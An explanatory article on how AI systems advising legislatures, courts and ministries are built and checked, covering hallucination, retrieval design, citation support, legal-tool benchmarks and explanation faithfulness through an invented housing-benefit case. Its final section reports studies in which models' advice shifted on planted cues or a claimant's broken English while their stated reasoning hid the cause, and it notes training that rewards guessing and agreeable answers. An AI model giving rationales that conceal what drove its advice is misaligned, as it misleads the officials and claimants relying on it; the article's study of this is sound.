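# AI systems that advise legislatures, courts and executive bodies: how they are built and what they must explain

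## What does it mean for an AI system to advise a branch of government?

An AI adviser is an AI system that supplies research, analysis, drafts or recommendations to a public body that keeps the power to decide. It may be a chatbot that a member of parliament asks about a bill, a search tool inside a ministry, or a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. AI advisers are already common in all three branches of government, and they can affect votes, orders and judgments.

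### What each branch decides

Most constitutions divide the work of governing among a legislature, an executive and courts. In the United Kingdom, according to Law Wales' *The three branches of government*, Parliament legislates, ministers and their departments formulate and implement policy, and judges interpret the legislation. In practice these roles overlap, because Parliament can delegate law-making power to ministers, who then write detailed rules with the force of law, known as subordinate legislation. Courts check that ministers stayed within that power through a procedure called judicial review. A British court can find a minister's rules unlawful, but it generally cannot set aside an Act of Parliament.

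An invented example, the housing-benefit case, shows how the three branches divide their work. A parliament is considering a bill that would limit a housing benefit to households below a set income and leave the ministry to define income. After the bill passes, the ministry writes the rules, including one that counts irregular earnings by averaging a claimant's last three months. A care worker who took extra shifts in those months applies, and a caseworker refuses her. She appeals, and the court has to decide whether the ministry applied its rule to her correctly and whether the statute allowed such a rule. The parliament, the ministry and the court each consult an AI adviser.

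The three bodies make different kinds of decisions. Parliament may set the income threshold at any level a majority will support, while the ministry has to work within the statute. The court has to apply the law to the facts of one person's case, whatever it thinks of the policy.

### Formal authority and influence

Formal authority is the legal power to make a decision, such as a vote, a judgment or an administrative order. Influence is the change that advice makes in what the holder of that power decides. Measuring influence requires comparing the decision made with the advice to the one the same person would have made without it. Agreement with the advice is weak evidence of influence, because a judge who was advised to allow the care worker's appeal might have allowed it anyway.

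In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) explained how one person can have formal authority over a decision while another has real authority, meaning effective control over it. They traced real authority to information. In their model, a superior asks a subordinate to look into possible projects. The superior has probability E of learning enough to judge the projects herself, and the subordinate has probability e. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. An uninformed superior does better to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a project she picked blindly could turn out much worse. The subordinate's proposal therefore settles the matter with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose a minister signs every file but can master only three in ten, while her adviser masters all of them. The adviser's proposals then decide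 seven files in ten.

How much a decision-maker loses by following an adviser's preferred project depends on how well their aims match. In the model, this match is a number α between 0 and 1, and she expects his preferred project to yield α times the value of her own best choice. Overload and urgency shift real authority to the adviser because they leave her less time to inform herself, and legislators, ministers and judges are often short of that time.

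Aghion and Tirole's model is about human subordinates, who care about their careers and perks, and one of its assumptions fits an AI adviser badly. It assumes that some projects would hurt the subordinate so much that, when he has learned nothing, he prefers to admit it and propose nothing. This is part of why it is sensible for a busy superior to sign his proposals. A language model has no such stake, and it can confidently propose something without any basis. An official who signs its advice unread therefore takes a risk that Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out.

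### The scale of advisory tasks

An AI system that advises can take on a smaller or larger part of a decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions a machine can take over into acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A system that carries out the action is not advising. The first three functions cover the five tasks below, which are ordered from the smallest role for the system to the largest.

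| Task | In the housing-benefit case | What is left to the official |
|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | The system fetches earlier statutes and rulings on irregular earnings | Reading them and drawing every conclusion |
| Summarising | It condenses 400 responses to a public consultation into two pages | Judging the matter from the two pages, or opening the originals |
| Drafting | It writes a first version of the rule on averaging | Editing a text that already contains choices |
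| Listing options | It sets out three ways to count earnings, with the cost of each | Choosing one, or thinking of a fourth |
| Recommending an outcome | It proposes that the caseworker refuse the claim | Accepting or rejecting the proposal |

The system's influence tends to grow down the table because each step gives it a choice the official would otherwise have made, such as what matters in the consultation, how to word the rule, or which alternatives to consider. The tasks lower in the table also save the official the reading that would have equipped her to disagree. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the help lowers E. The order is only approximate, because a draft that includes a contested definition without flagging it can settle more than a fair list of options does.

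An AI system can influence its readers even when it only summarises. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) notes that a model can alter, omit or add information when it summarises a source, and so change the framing that reaches the reader. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of slanted summaries by showing 2,004 people mock search pages on publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Readers' attitudes moved towards the summary's side by about a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. Support for policies moved less, and the shift was clear only when the summary stressed harms. These effects are small, and because the researchers slanted the summaries on purpose and tested members of the public,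 the experiment doesn't show how often real summaries are slanted or how a committee clerk would react. Readers may also not notice this influence. In *First Impressions*, an experiment with 278 people on Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that participants often underestimated how far the summaries had affected their judgment.

The scale orders tasks by how much of the decision they take over, and an adviser can still do a light task badly. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales and their staff, lists summarising as a potentially useful task, provided that someone checks the summary. Legal research is also at the light end of the scale, because it is mostly a matter of finding documents. The guidance advises against using AI for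 it on grounds of accuracy, since a chatbot is a poor way to find new information that the judge cannot verify independently.

### How a language model produces text

Most newer AI advisers are built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, selects one, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the answer is complete. This procedure does not look up facts. Developers can attach a search tool so that the model works from fetched documents, but the model still generates the answer in the same way.

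A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement, such as an invented court case, that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate a body of text. Models seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model that has not met a particular date often enough cannot tell it from 364 plausible wrong ones, but it still produces dates because the text it imitates contains them. Kalai and colleagues made this precise by comparing the task of writing statements with the task of sorting a half-and-half mixture of true and false statements into valid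 and invalid. They proved that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, as long as plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths and the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, meaning that they match how often its statements are correct. They also recover a simpler bound for facts without a pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of the birthdays wrong.

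The result holds even if the training text contains no errors. It applies to models that have completed only the first stage of training, so it does not predict the error rate of a finished product. Still, it suggests that an AI adviser is likely to be weak on law that rarely appears in its training text. A minor tribunal's ruling on how to average a care worker's shifts may appear once, while a landmark judgment appears in thousands of documents.

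Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Developers who tune models to do well on these tests therefore teach them to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main tests are scored so that models no longer lose points for honestly saying "I don't know".

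*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds another explanation, which is that developers also train models on human ratings, and raters prefer answers that agree with them. On that account, a clerk who asks an AI adviser for evidence that the income limit will work may get more encouragement than the evidence warrants. It also cites a 2024 proof, by another Xu and co-authors, that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. If the proof is correct, public bodies cannot wait for a model that makes no errors, so they have to plan how to manage and disclose them. A model can still decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would be useless. Adviser systems have to fall somewhere between that program and one that guesses when it doesn't know.

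### The older tool: the risk score

Courts and agencies took advice from machines long before language models, mostly as statistical risk scores. A risk score estimates the probability of one defined event from a few recorded facts about a person. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on such scores in criminal justice, where American judges see them when they decide on bail, sentence or parole. The best known are COMPAS, a commercial product, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Most of these tools rely on fairly old statistics, though people often call them AI. The PSA adds up points for nine factors, and its designers appear to have set the points by rounding the weights from a logistic regression to whole numbers. Logistic regression is a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

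The calculation yields a probability, which somebody must turn into a label such as "high risk". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that whether a 35% chance of reoffending counts as high is a question of values, which data cannot settle. Whoever sets the cut-off has therefore made part of the judgment before the judge sees the case. The judge still decides, and may weigh things that the score leaves out, such as remorse.

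A risk score can be wrong, but it cannot invent a precedent, because its only output is a number or a label. It also returns the same result for the same facts, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave a different answer each time it was asked for the same birthday. Researchers can check a score's predictions against what later happened. For six pretrial tools, one systematic review found values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of predictive power, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That check is incomplete, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A language model's memo on the meaning of "income" often has no later event to check it against. The language model's advantage is that it can do every task on the scale for all three branches, whereas a ministry could use a risk score for housing-benefit claims only to flag those likely to contain an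 error.

Risk scores are at or near the heavy end of that scale, yet Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A heavy task gives an adviser more room to influence the outcome, but officials may still ignore the advice.

### Three obligations that people run together

Calls for "transparent" AI advice usually mix up three obligations, which bind different people.

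Whoever builds or buys the system must ensure that its design shows users what they need to see. The official who asks about irregular earnings needs to see which documents an answer is based on and where the system has found nothing. She needs this while she is still deciding, in a form she can check in the time she has.

The duty to disclose that an AI system was consulted falls on the judge, lawyer, official or legislator who used it, and it can be limited. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary holds judges personally responsible for whatever is issued in their name and tells them always to read the underlying documents, but it does not generally expect them to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Lawyers who use AI responsibly do not ordinarily have to mention it either, though a judge may ask them to confirm that they have checked their citations. If a person without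 a lawyer seems to have used a chatbot, the judge may ask whether they did and what they did to check its accuracy.

A public body owes reasons to the person its decision affects. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) explains the function of this obligation in American administrative law. Agencies know more about their subject than the legislatures that create them and the courts that review them. A court that cannot judge whether an agency was right can still check that it gave reasons and considered all the evidence. Those reasons must be the true ones, not a plausible justification made up afterwards.

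A body can meet one of these obligations and fail the others. The caseworker's screen may link every statement to its source, but the care worker will never see that screen. The ministry may disclose in its letter that an AI system assisted with the claim without explaining why it refused the claim. Or the letter may set out the averaging rule, her three months of pay and the resulting figure without mentioning AI. She would then have what she needs for an appeal, provided the caseworker acted on those grounds. She couldn't tell this from the letter, which would read the same if he had accepted the system's recommendation and had it write the grounds afterwards.

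## How can the system be built so that its claims can be checked against sources?

An official can check an AI adviser's claims only if the system shows where each one comes from. Most legal research systems try to do this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model fetches documents from a collection and answers from them. Retrieval can give the model even an obscure ruling, but the model can still misstate it, so builders have to add steps before and after the model writes its answer.

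*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built with judges and staff of the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A company suing over a debt can ask for a default judgment if the debtor never responds. The system reads the case file, recommends whether to treat each legal requirement for the judgment as satisfied, and quotes the evidence. Without it, the court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers reviewed 188 cases where the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it entirely.

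The housing-benefit case can illustrate the same steps. Suppose the income limit is 2,000 a month. Regulation 8 is the three-month averaging rule. Regulation 9 requires a twelve-month average instead if the claimant worked unusually long hours in the last three months, as the care worker did. Her three-month average is 2,150 and her twelve-month average is 1,850, so her claim depends on which regulation applies. The caseworker asks his AI adviser whether she is over the limit.

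### From the question to a draft

To give a checkable answer, the system first needs the facts that the answer depends on, and questions often leave one out. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A federal rule sets a 30-day limit, but another part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The system should therefore record the jurisdiction, the relevant date, the stage of the proceedings and the type of party, and ask for whatever is missing before it searches. If the caseworker asks how far the care worker's three-month average exceeds the limit, he has already assumed that regulation 8 applies. A better form would ask him for the date of her claim and her usual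 hours.

The collection of sources that the system searches can be too narrow. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. One of them, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, searched only articles by the company's own lawyers and gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. A collection can also be out of date or fail to distinguish binding law from commentary. The ministry should therefore load statutes, regulations, judgments and official data from their official publishers, and store with each document its issuing body, its legal status and the dates on which it was in force. It should also keep old versions, because the law on the date of a claim may differ from today's. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose testing legal AI systems against a frozen snapshot of the sources for a given date. A ministry could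 use such snapshots to establish later which sources its adviser could have found.

Retrieval selects a few passages from this collection. A common method converts every passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The software converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Worledge and colleagues split their files at page boundaries, which kept tables and headings together, and fetched four or ten pages for each requirement.

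However, similar wording is a poor guide to legal relevance. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. In the housing-benefit case, the search finds regulation 8 through the words "average" and "earnings" but misses regulation 9, which uses the phrase "exceptional hours" instead. The ministry could reduce such failures by combining keyword and embedding search, filtering by date and jurisdiction, and linking every rule to its exceptions so that the software fetches them together.

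A builder has to test the search method and the language model together, because no search method is best with every model. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight research systems, each of which combined one of two search methods with one of four language models. On questions about the EU's data protection regulation, GPT-5 made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its answers with keyword search and in 36% with embedding search. GPT-4 did so in 31% of its answers with keyword search and in 20% with embedding search.

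When drafting, the model may use the nearest available source if the right one is missing. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with excerpts from US court opinions that cite an earlier case. The models had to choose from a list the holding that stated what the earlier case had decided. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Most were small, cheap models, and those that could reason step by step ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so stronger models may do better.

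Worledge and colleagues limit this risk by having the model gather its evidence before it writes. The model first extracts quotations and tables from the retrieved pages. Ordinary software then looks for each one in the original file, replaces it with the exact text found there, and discards any it cannot find. The model then writes its recommendation using the passages that remain. If none remain, the draft should say so. An invented quotation should fail the lookup, but the model can still misread a genuine one.

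Each claim in the draft needs its own source passage. If a paragraph ends with a single link, the reader can't tell which sentence it supports, and a link to a 90-page judgment leaves them to search for the relevant passage. Some claims may have no link. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. They suspected that the tool added citations after writing and left out cases that Westlaw had flagged as bad law, which would leave the reader without a source for the claims most likely to be wrong. A better design splits the draft into single claims, links each to a highlighted passage in the original, and marks any claim that has no source. On the caseworker's screen, the figure of 2,150 would link to three payslips and the averaging rule to the text of regulation 8.

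### Checking the draft and keeping a record

A passage can be genuine and on topic without supporting the claim attached to it, so a second model or a person must separately check each claim against its passage. This check needs more than a yes-or-no answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz use different labels for direct support, support that requires a legal inference, and partial support, where the source backs only a narrower claim. Their other labels cover passages that contradict the claim, don't address it or don't apply to the case, and questions on which the law is unsettled.

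Automated checks help, but they miss errors and raise false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and added misstatements of case holdings written by language models. They asked AI agents with access to legal databases to find the errors. An agent running on GPT-5 found 84% of them, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the newer Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct. The researchers put errors into half of the excerpts, so we should expect false alarms to make up a larger share of the flags in documents with fewer errors.

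Some of these mistakes come from gaps in the databases. The test contained 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) similarly argues that when a check uses a citation graph, a map of which legal texts cite which, the graph's coverage of the law determines the hallucination rate that the check reports. When the system finds no match, it should therefore search further before calling a source invented.

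Two models can also check each other. Demir paired the most accurate text-generating model with a model that only assigns a probability to each possible answer, and accepted an answer only when the two agreed. This halved the number of wrong citations, but a person had to review the cases on which the models disagreed. In the housing-benefit case, the check compares "earnings are averaged over three months" with regulation 8 and finds direct support, because regulation 8 contains that exact rule and does not mention regulation 9.

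The support check can also pass a claim that accurately reports a law no longer in force. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI presented a California ruling on car searches as good law and cited the later case that had overturned it. The error can be harder to spot when the cited case is still valid, as in another answer where Lexis+ AI relied on such a case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled.

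To catch such errors, the system needs a citator, a service that tracks how later laws and judgments treat earlier ones. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note that CourtListener does not record whether a precedent is still good law, so an American public body may have to pay for this information or compile it. The system should show the citator's warning next to the passage, since removing the citation without notice would recreate the problem with Westlaw's tool. If the caseworker's search also returned a tribunal ruling that overtime never counts as income, he would see from the warning that the ruling concerned a benefit parliament has since repealed.

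A person then reviews the draft. To test whether cited passages help reviewers, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students to review default judgments and gave a randomly chosen group their system's recommendations. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes for each. Students who used the system were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about a quarter less time on each requirement. The gains were clearest on requirements that meant searching many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment. The assisted students caught most of the system's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unassisted students had answered correctly. The students had more than twice as long per case as the court's staff usually do, so the trial does not show how well staff would catch such mistakes under normal time pressure.

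A reviewer who opens only the cited passages will miss any error that those passages don't reveal. The caseworker clicks on regulation 8, sees that it matches the draft, checks the payslips and refuses the claim. To find the exception, he needed to read the neighbouring regulations or run his own search. The system could have prompted him to do so by listing the related provisions it had not used.

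The last step is to log the whole process. Without a log, nobody can reliably reconstruct the advice, because the system may have changed since. Magesh and colleagues saw the tools' answers change during their study, especially those of Lexis+ AI, and could not tell whether the vendor had changed the underlying model or another part of the system. Even an unchanged model may answer the same question differently. The log therefore has to contain the output itself, as well as the question, the date, the version of the collection, the passages fetched, the model's version and settings, the results of the checks, and any changes the official made.

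When the care worker appeals, the log can show where the advice went wrong. It records that regulation 9 was in the collection but not among the passages fetched, so the ministry has to repair its search. If the software had fetched regulation 9 and the model had not used it, the ministry would have to change the drafting step or the model. Magesh and colleagues could not confidently tell these two failures apart in the commercial tools, because they could see which documents each tool had fetched but not which parts of them had reached the model. A public body that buys a system should therefore ask for this information in the contract.

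### Measuring citation support

Citation support is whether the source cited for a statement backs it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of it. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement.

Suppose the ministry samples its adviser's answers, and the sample contains 40 statements and 50 citations. Reviewers find that 30 statements are fully supported and that 41 citations support the statements they are attached to.

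- Citation recall = 30 / 40 = 75%
- Citation precision = 41 / 50 = 82%

Ten statements therefore lack full support, and nine citations would mislead readers or waste their time. The ministry needs to know both recall and precision, because a system can do well on one and badly on the other. A system that attached the whole collection to every statement would have high recall and very low precision. One that supported a single statement perfectly and left the other 39 without a source would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 2.5%.

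Some citations support only part of a sentence. Suppose a sentence states both the averaging rule and the care worker's average, citing regulation 8 for the rule and the payslips for the figure. Under Liu, Zhang and Liang's definition, both count as supporting citations because together they support the whole sentence. Without the payslips, the sentence would lack full support, and the citation to regulation 8 would not count towards precision. Splitting sentences into single claims avoids most of these cases.

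In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four AI search engines and found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall) and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Those products are long out of date, but the study also found that answers people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, which is still a useful warning to anyone who plans to judge a system by user satisfaction. The researchers suspected that systems which copied closely from their sources cited them accurately but often included text that did not answer the question.

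A low error rate per claim can still mean that many answers contain an error. In the study by Das and colleagues, only 1.5% of the claims that GPT-5 with keyword search made about the data protection regulation were unsupported. But its answers contained about 18 claims on average, and 20% of the answers had at least one unsupported claim. That is close to the rate of about 24% (1 − 0.985¹⁸) we would expect if each of 18 claims independently had a 1.5% chance of being unsupported. A buyer should therefore ask whether a vendor's error rate refers to claims or to answers.

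Recall and precision don't measure how much a statement matters. The ten unsupported statements in the ministry's sample might all be background remarks, or one might be the reason for refusing a claim. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest giving more weight to statements that could change what a person does, such as those about a deadline or a right.

### Invented, misread and missing sources

An invented source is the easiest error to detect, because a complete database will have no matching entry. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.2% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024 but was 6.6% for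 GPT-5.1, so newer models don't necessarily cite cases more accurately.

A real source passes the lookup even if the model has misread it. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had decided. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, some of them in judges' own orders. In 933 of these matters, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it did not support. Detecting such errors requires comparing the claim with the cited passage, and sometimes with the rest of the judgment, since a court may describe an argument at length before rejecting it.

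A citation check examines only the citations that are there, so it can't catch a relevant source that the system left out. Everything the advice on the care worker's claim says about regulation 8 is true, so the advice could have a citation recall and precision of 100% and still be wrong. Magesh and colleagues saw similar failures in real tools. They asked Ask Practical Law AI whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The question is about negligence, but the tool fetched documents about motions to dismiss in areas such as bankruptcy and patent law.

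Finding omissions requires some idea of what the answer should contain. Before deployment, the ministry can write test questions, have experienced caseworkers list the provisions each answer needs, and measure how many of those provisions the search finds. In daily use, the system can run a second search with different wording and show the official any important documents that the draft does not cite. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a similar approach to summaries of witness testimony, pointing out both omissions and unsupported claims to the reviewer. These methods will find some missing sources but cannot prove that a search was complete.

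### How legal research tools have performed

Magesh and colleagues' study from spring 2024 is still the usual baseline for commercial tools. LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free", and Thomson Reuters had made similar claims. The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick ones the tools were known to fail. The questions covered general legal research, differences between jurisdictions and over time, simple facts about cases, and users' mistaken premises about the law. The researchers scored the answers by hand, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its key claims.

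| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI matched the hallucination rate of Lexis+ AI mainly because it answered far fewer questions. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often after it had found relevant documents. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so these figures do not estimate how often the tools make mistakes in everyday use.

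Newer tests are more favourable to AI, but they measure different things. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians scored answers to 200 US legal research questions without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for half of the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. Three legal products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. ChatGPT did as well as the legal products on accuracy, with 80%, but scored six points lower on sources. Scores were 14 points lower on average when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

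These results probably overstate somewhat how well the tools perform. The questions specified the jurisdiction to search, which made framing and retrieval easier. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, and at least one participant was a Vals AI customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders were missing. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools have improved since 2024.

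In a test from August 2026, Das and colleagues counted unsupported claims in research systems, not commercial products. They used 317 questions on the data protection regulation and a national civil code in French. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8% for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code to 48% for a small Llama model with embedding search on the data protection regulation. Many of these claims went beyond the evidence without contradicting it. The share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence contradicted ranged from 5% to 28%.

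The studies also disagree about questions with a false premise. The commercial tools in Magesh and colleagues' test were more accurate on these than on any other type of question, and often corrected the user. Das and colleagues found high error rates on such questions in a separate set written by legal experts. The ministry therefore can't rely on the adviser to correct a caseworker whose question wrongly assumes that regulation 8 applies.

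*From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes quickly, and that each covers particular tools and tasks at one point in time. In October 2026, Demir still cited the 2024 rates for commercial research tools. To learn how often its AI adviser is wrong, a public body will have to test it on its own questions and collection. The test should include questions whose answer depends on an exception or on a document missing from the collection, and the body should repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model or the search.

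## Does the reasoning the system gives show how it reached its advice?

An official who checks the citations can learn whether the sources support the advice, but not whether those sources led the system to give it. An AI adviser can quote the right regulation accurately and still have based its recommendation on something else in the file, such as the claimant's name or spelling.

### Justification and faithful explanation

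A justification gives grounds that would support the advice, while a faithful explanation names the factors that produced it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) draws a similar distinction for human decision-makers, who explain a decision by identifying the main factors that led to it and justify it by also saying why it is right.

The difference matters most where the rules leave room for judgment. Suppose regulation 9 in the housing-benefit case does not define "exceptional hours", and two care workers did the same shifts. The system advises that one worked exceptional hours, because she did 15 more a week than usual, and that the other did not, because such peaks are normal in care work. Either answer is defensible on its own. But if the system treated the two differently because one of them wrote in broken English, neither reason is a faithful explanation of how it reached its advice.

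An explanation can also be faithful when the advice is bad. For the original claim, the system did base its advice on the three-month average, but that was the wrong average. The faithful explanation is still useful, because a caseworker who knows which rule the system applied can ask whether it was the right one.

### Four kinds of explanation

The explanation of a simple risk score is easy to trust because it is the calculation itself. Suppose the ministry scores claims for likely errors. It adds two points for irregular earnings, one for a recent change of address and one for a missing payslip, and a caseworker looks at every claim with three points or more. The care worker gets two points for the irregular earnings from her shifts and one for a missing payslip, and nothing else affects her score. These points, or feature weights, don't explain why irregular earnings predict errors, and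 a factor such as address may stand in for another, such as ethnicity. For more complex statistical models, analysts have to estimate the weights afterwards, using methods that suit language models poorly. A common one averages how much the prediction changes when a factor is added to each possible combination of the others.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the answer, for example "had your average income been 2,000 or less, you would have qualified". Anyone with access to the system can verify it by making the change and running the system again. It can still mislead if a claim fails for more than one reason. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets over the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A language model explained the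 refusal by the assets alone. The explanation was true, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

According to Arunkumar V, changing the facts that an explanation cites can reverse a refusal only if those facts include at least one from every set that is enough for a refusal by itself. In the example, these sets are {assets} and {home}, so citing {assets} misses the second set, while citing {assets, home} covers both.

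He applied this criterion to 141,750 explanations by 20 models, covering seven rule systems, including those for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. When a request was refused for several reasons, the five most advanced models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough facts in 92% to 99% of cases. The weakest model did so in 23%. Checking whether the cited reason was correct detected explanations that cited too few facts no better than chance, because a correct but incomplete reason passes the check. Most of the models did better when the prompt asked for every rule that caused the refusal.

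A language model generates the written rationale for its advice the same way it generates any other text, so the rationale tends to contain the reasons people usually give for such advice. Training can strengthen this tendency. *JPO* (2026) describes a system for predicting criminal judgments that learned from rationales written by a larger model. The larger model was given both the facts and the real judgment, and in early experiments it worked backwards from the judgment. The developers then made it reason forwards from the facts. The system trained on the resulting rationales predicted criminal sentences better and responded more reliably when someone changed a decisive fact.

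Reasoning models also write a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. The model uses this text when it produces the answer, so the text can be part of the computation. Users of many newer commercial models see only a summary of it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from legibility, which means that a person can follow the text, and from coverage, which means that the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A chain of thought could be legible and have coverage, yet still omit a factor that changed the answer, such as broken English in the input.

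### The standard test of faithfulness

Researchers can't yet read the causes of an answer directly from a large model's internal numbers, so they usually test explanations by changing one factor in the question, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the advice changes. If it does, they check whether that factor appears in the explanation as a reason.

Suppose the ministry takes 200 claims that depend on whether the claimant's hours were exceptional. It prepares two versions of each claimant's statement with the same facts, one in fluent English and one with grammatical mistakes. The advice differs in 40 of the 200 pairs, and in 12 of those 40 the explanation mentions the claimant's English.

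- Disclosure rate = 12 / 40 = 30%

The 160 pairs in which the advice stayed the same don't count, because they contain no change to explain. In the other 28 pairs, the caseworker would read about shift patterns and learn nothing about how language influenced the advice.

The disclosure rate doesn't measure how often a factor changes the advice. If another system's advice flipped in 100 pairs and its explanations named the cause in 60, its disclosure rate would be twice as high, but it would leave 40 flips unexplained instead of 28. The ministry should look at both numbers.

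Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, some flips may be noise. The direction of the flips helps separate noise from bias. If 33 of the 40 flips favour the fluent version and seven favour the other, fluent claimants do better by 13 percentage points ((33 − 7) / 200). Chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 tests. A split of 20 to 20 would suggest that the advice is unstable without favouring either group.

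The test can also change a fact that ought to matter. For *JPO*, legal experts edited one decisive fact in each of 500 criminal cases, such as the quantity of drugs, so that the outcome should change. If the ministry cuts a claimant's extra hours to zero and the system still finds them exceptional, the hours did not produce the advice, even if the rationale cites them.

### What the tests have found

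The standard test became prominent in 2023, when Turpin and co-authors used it on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They planted cues in the prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the cues systematically shifted the models' answers but did not appear in their chains of thought.

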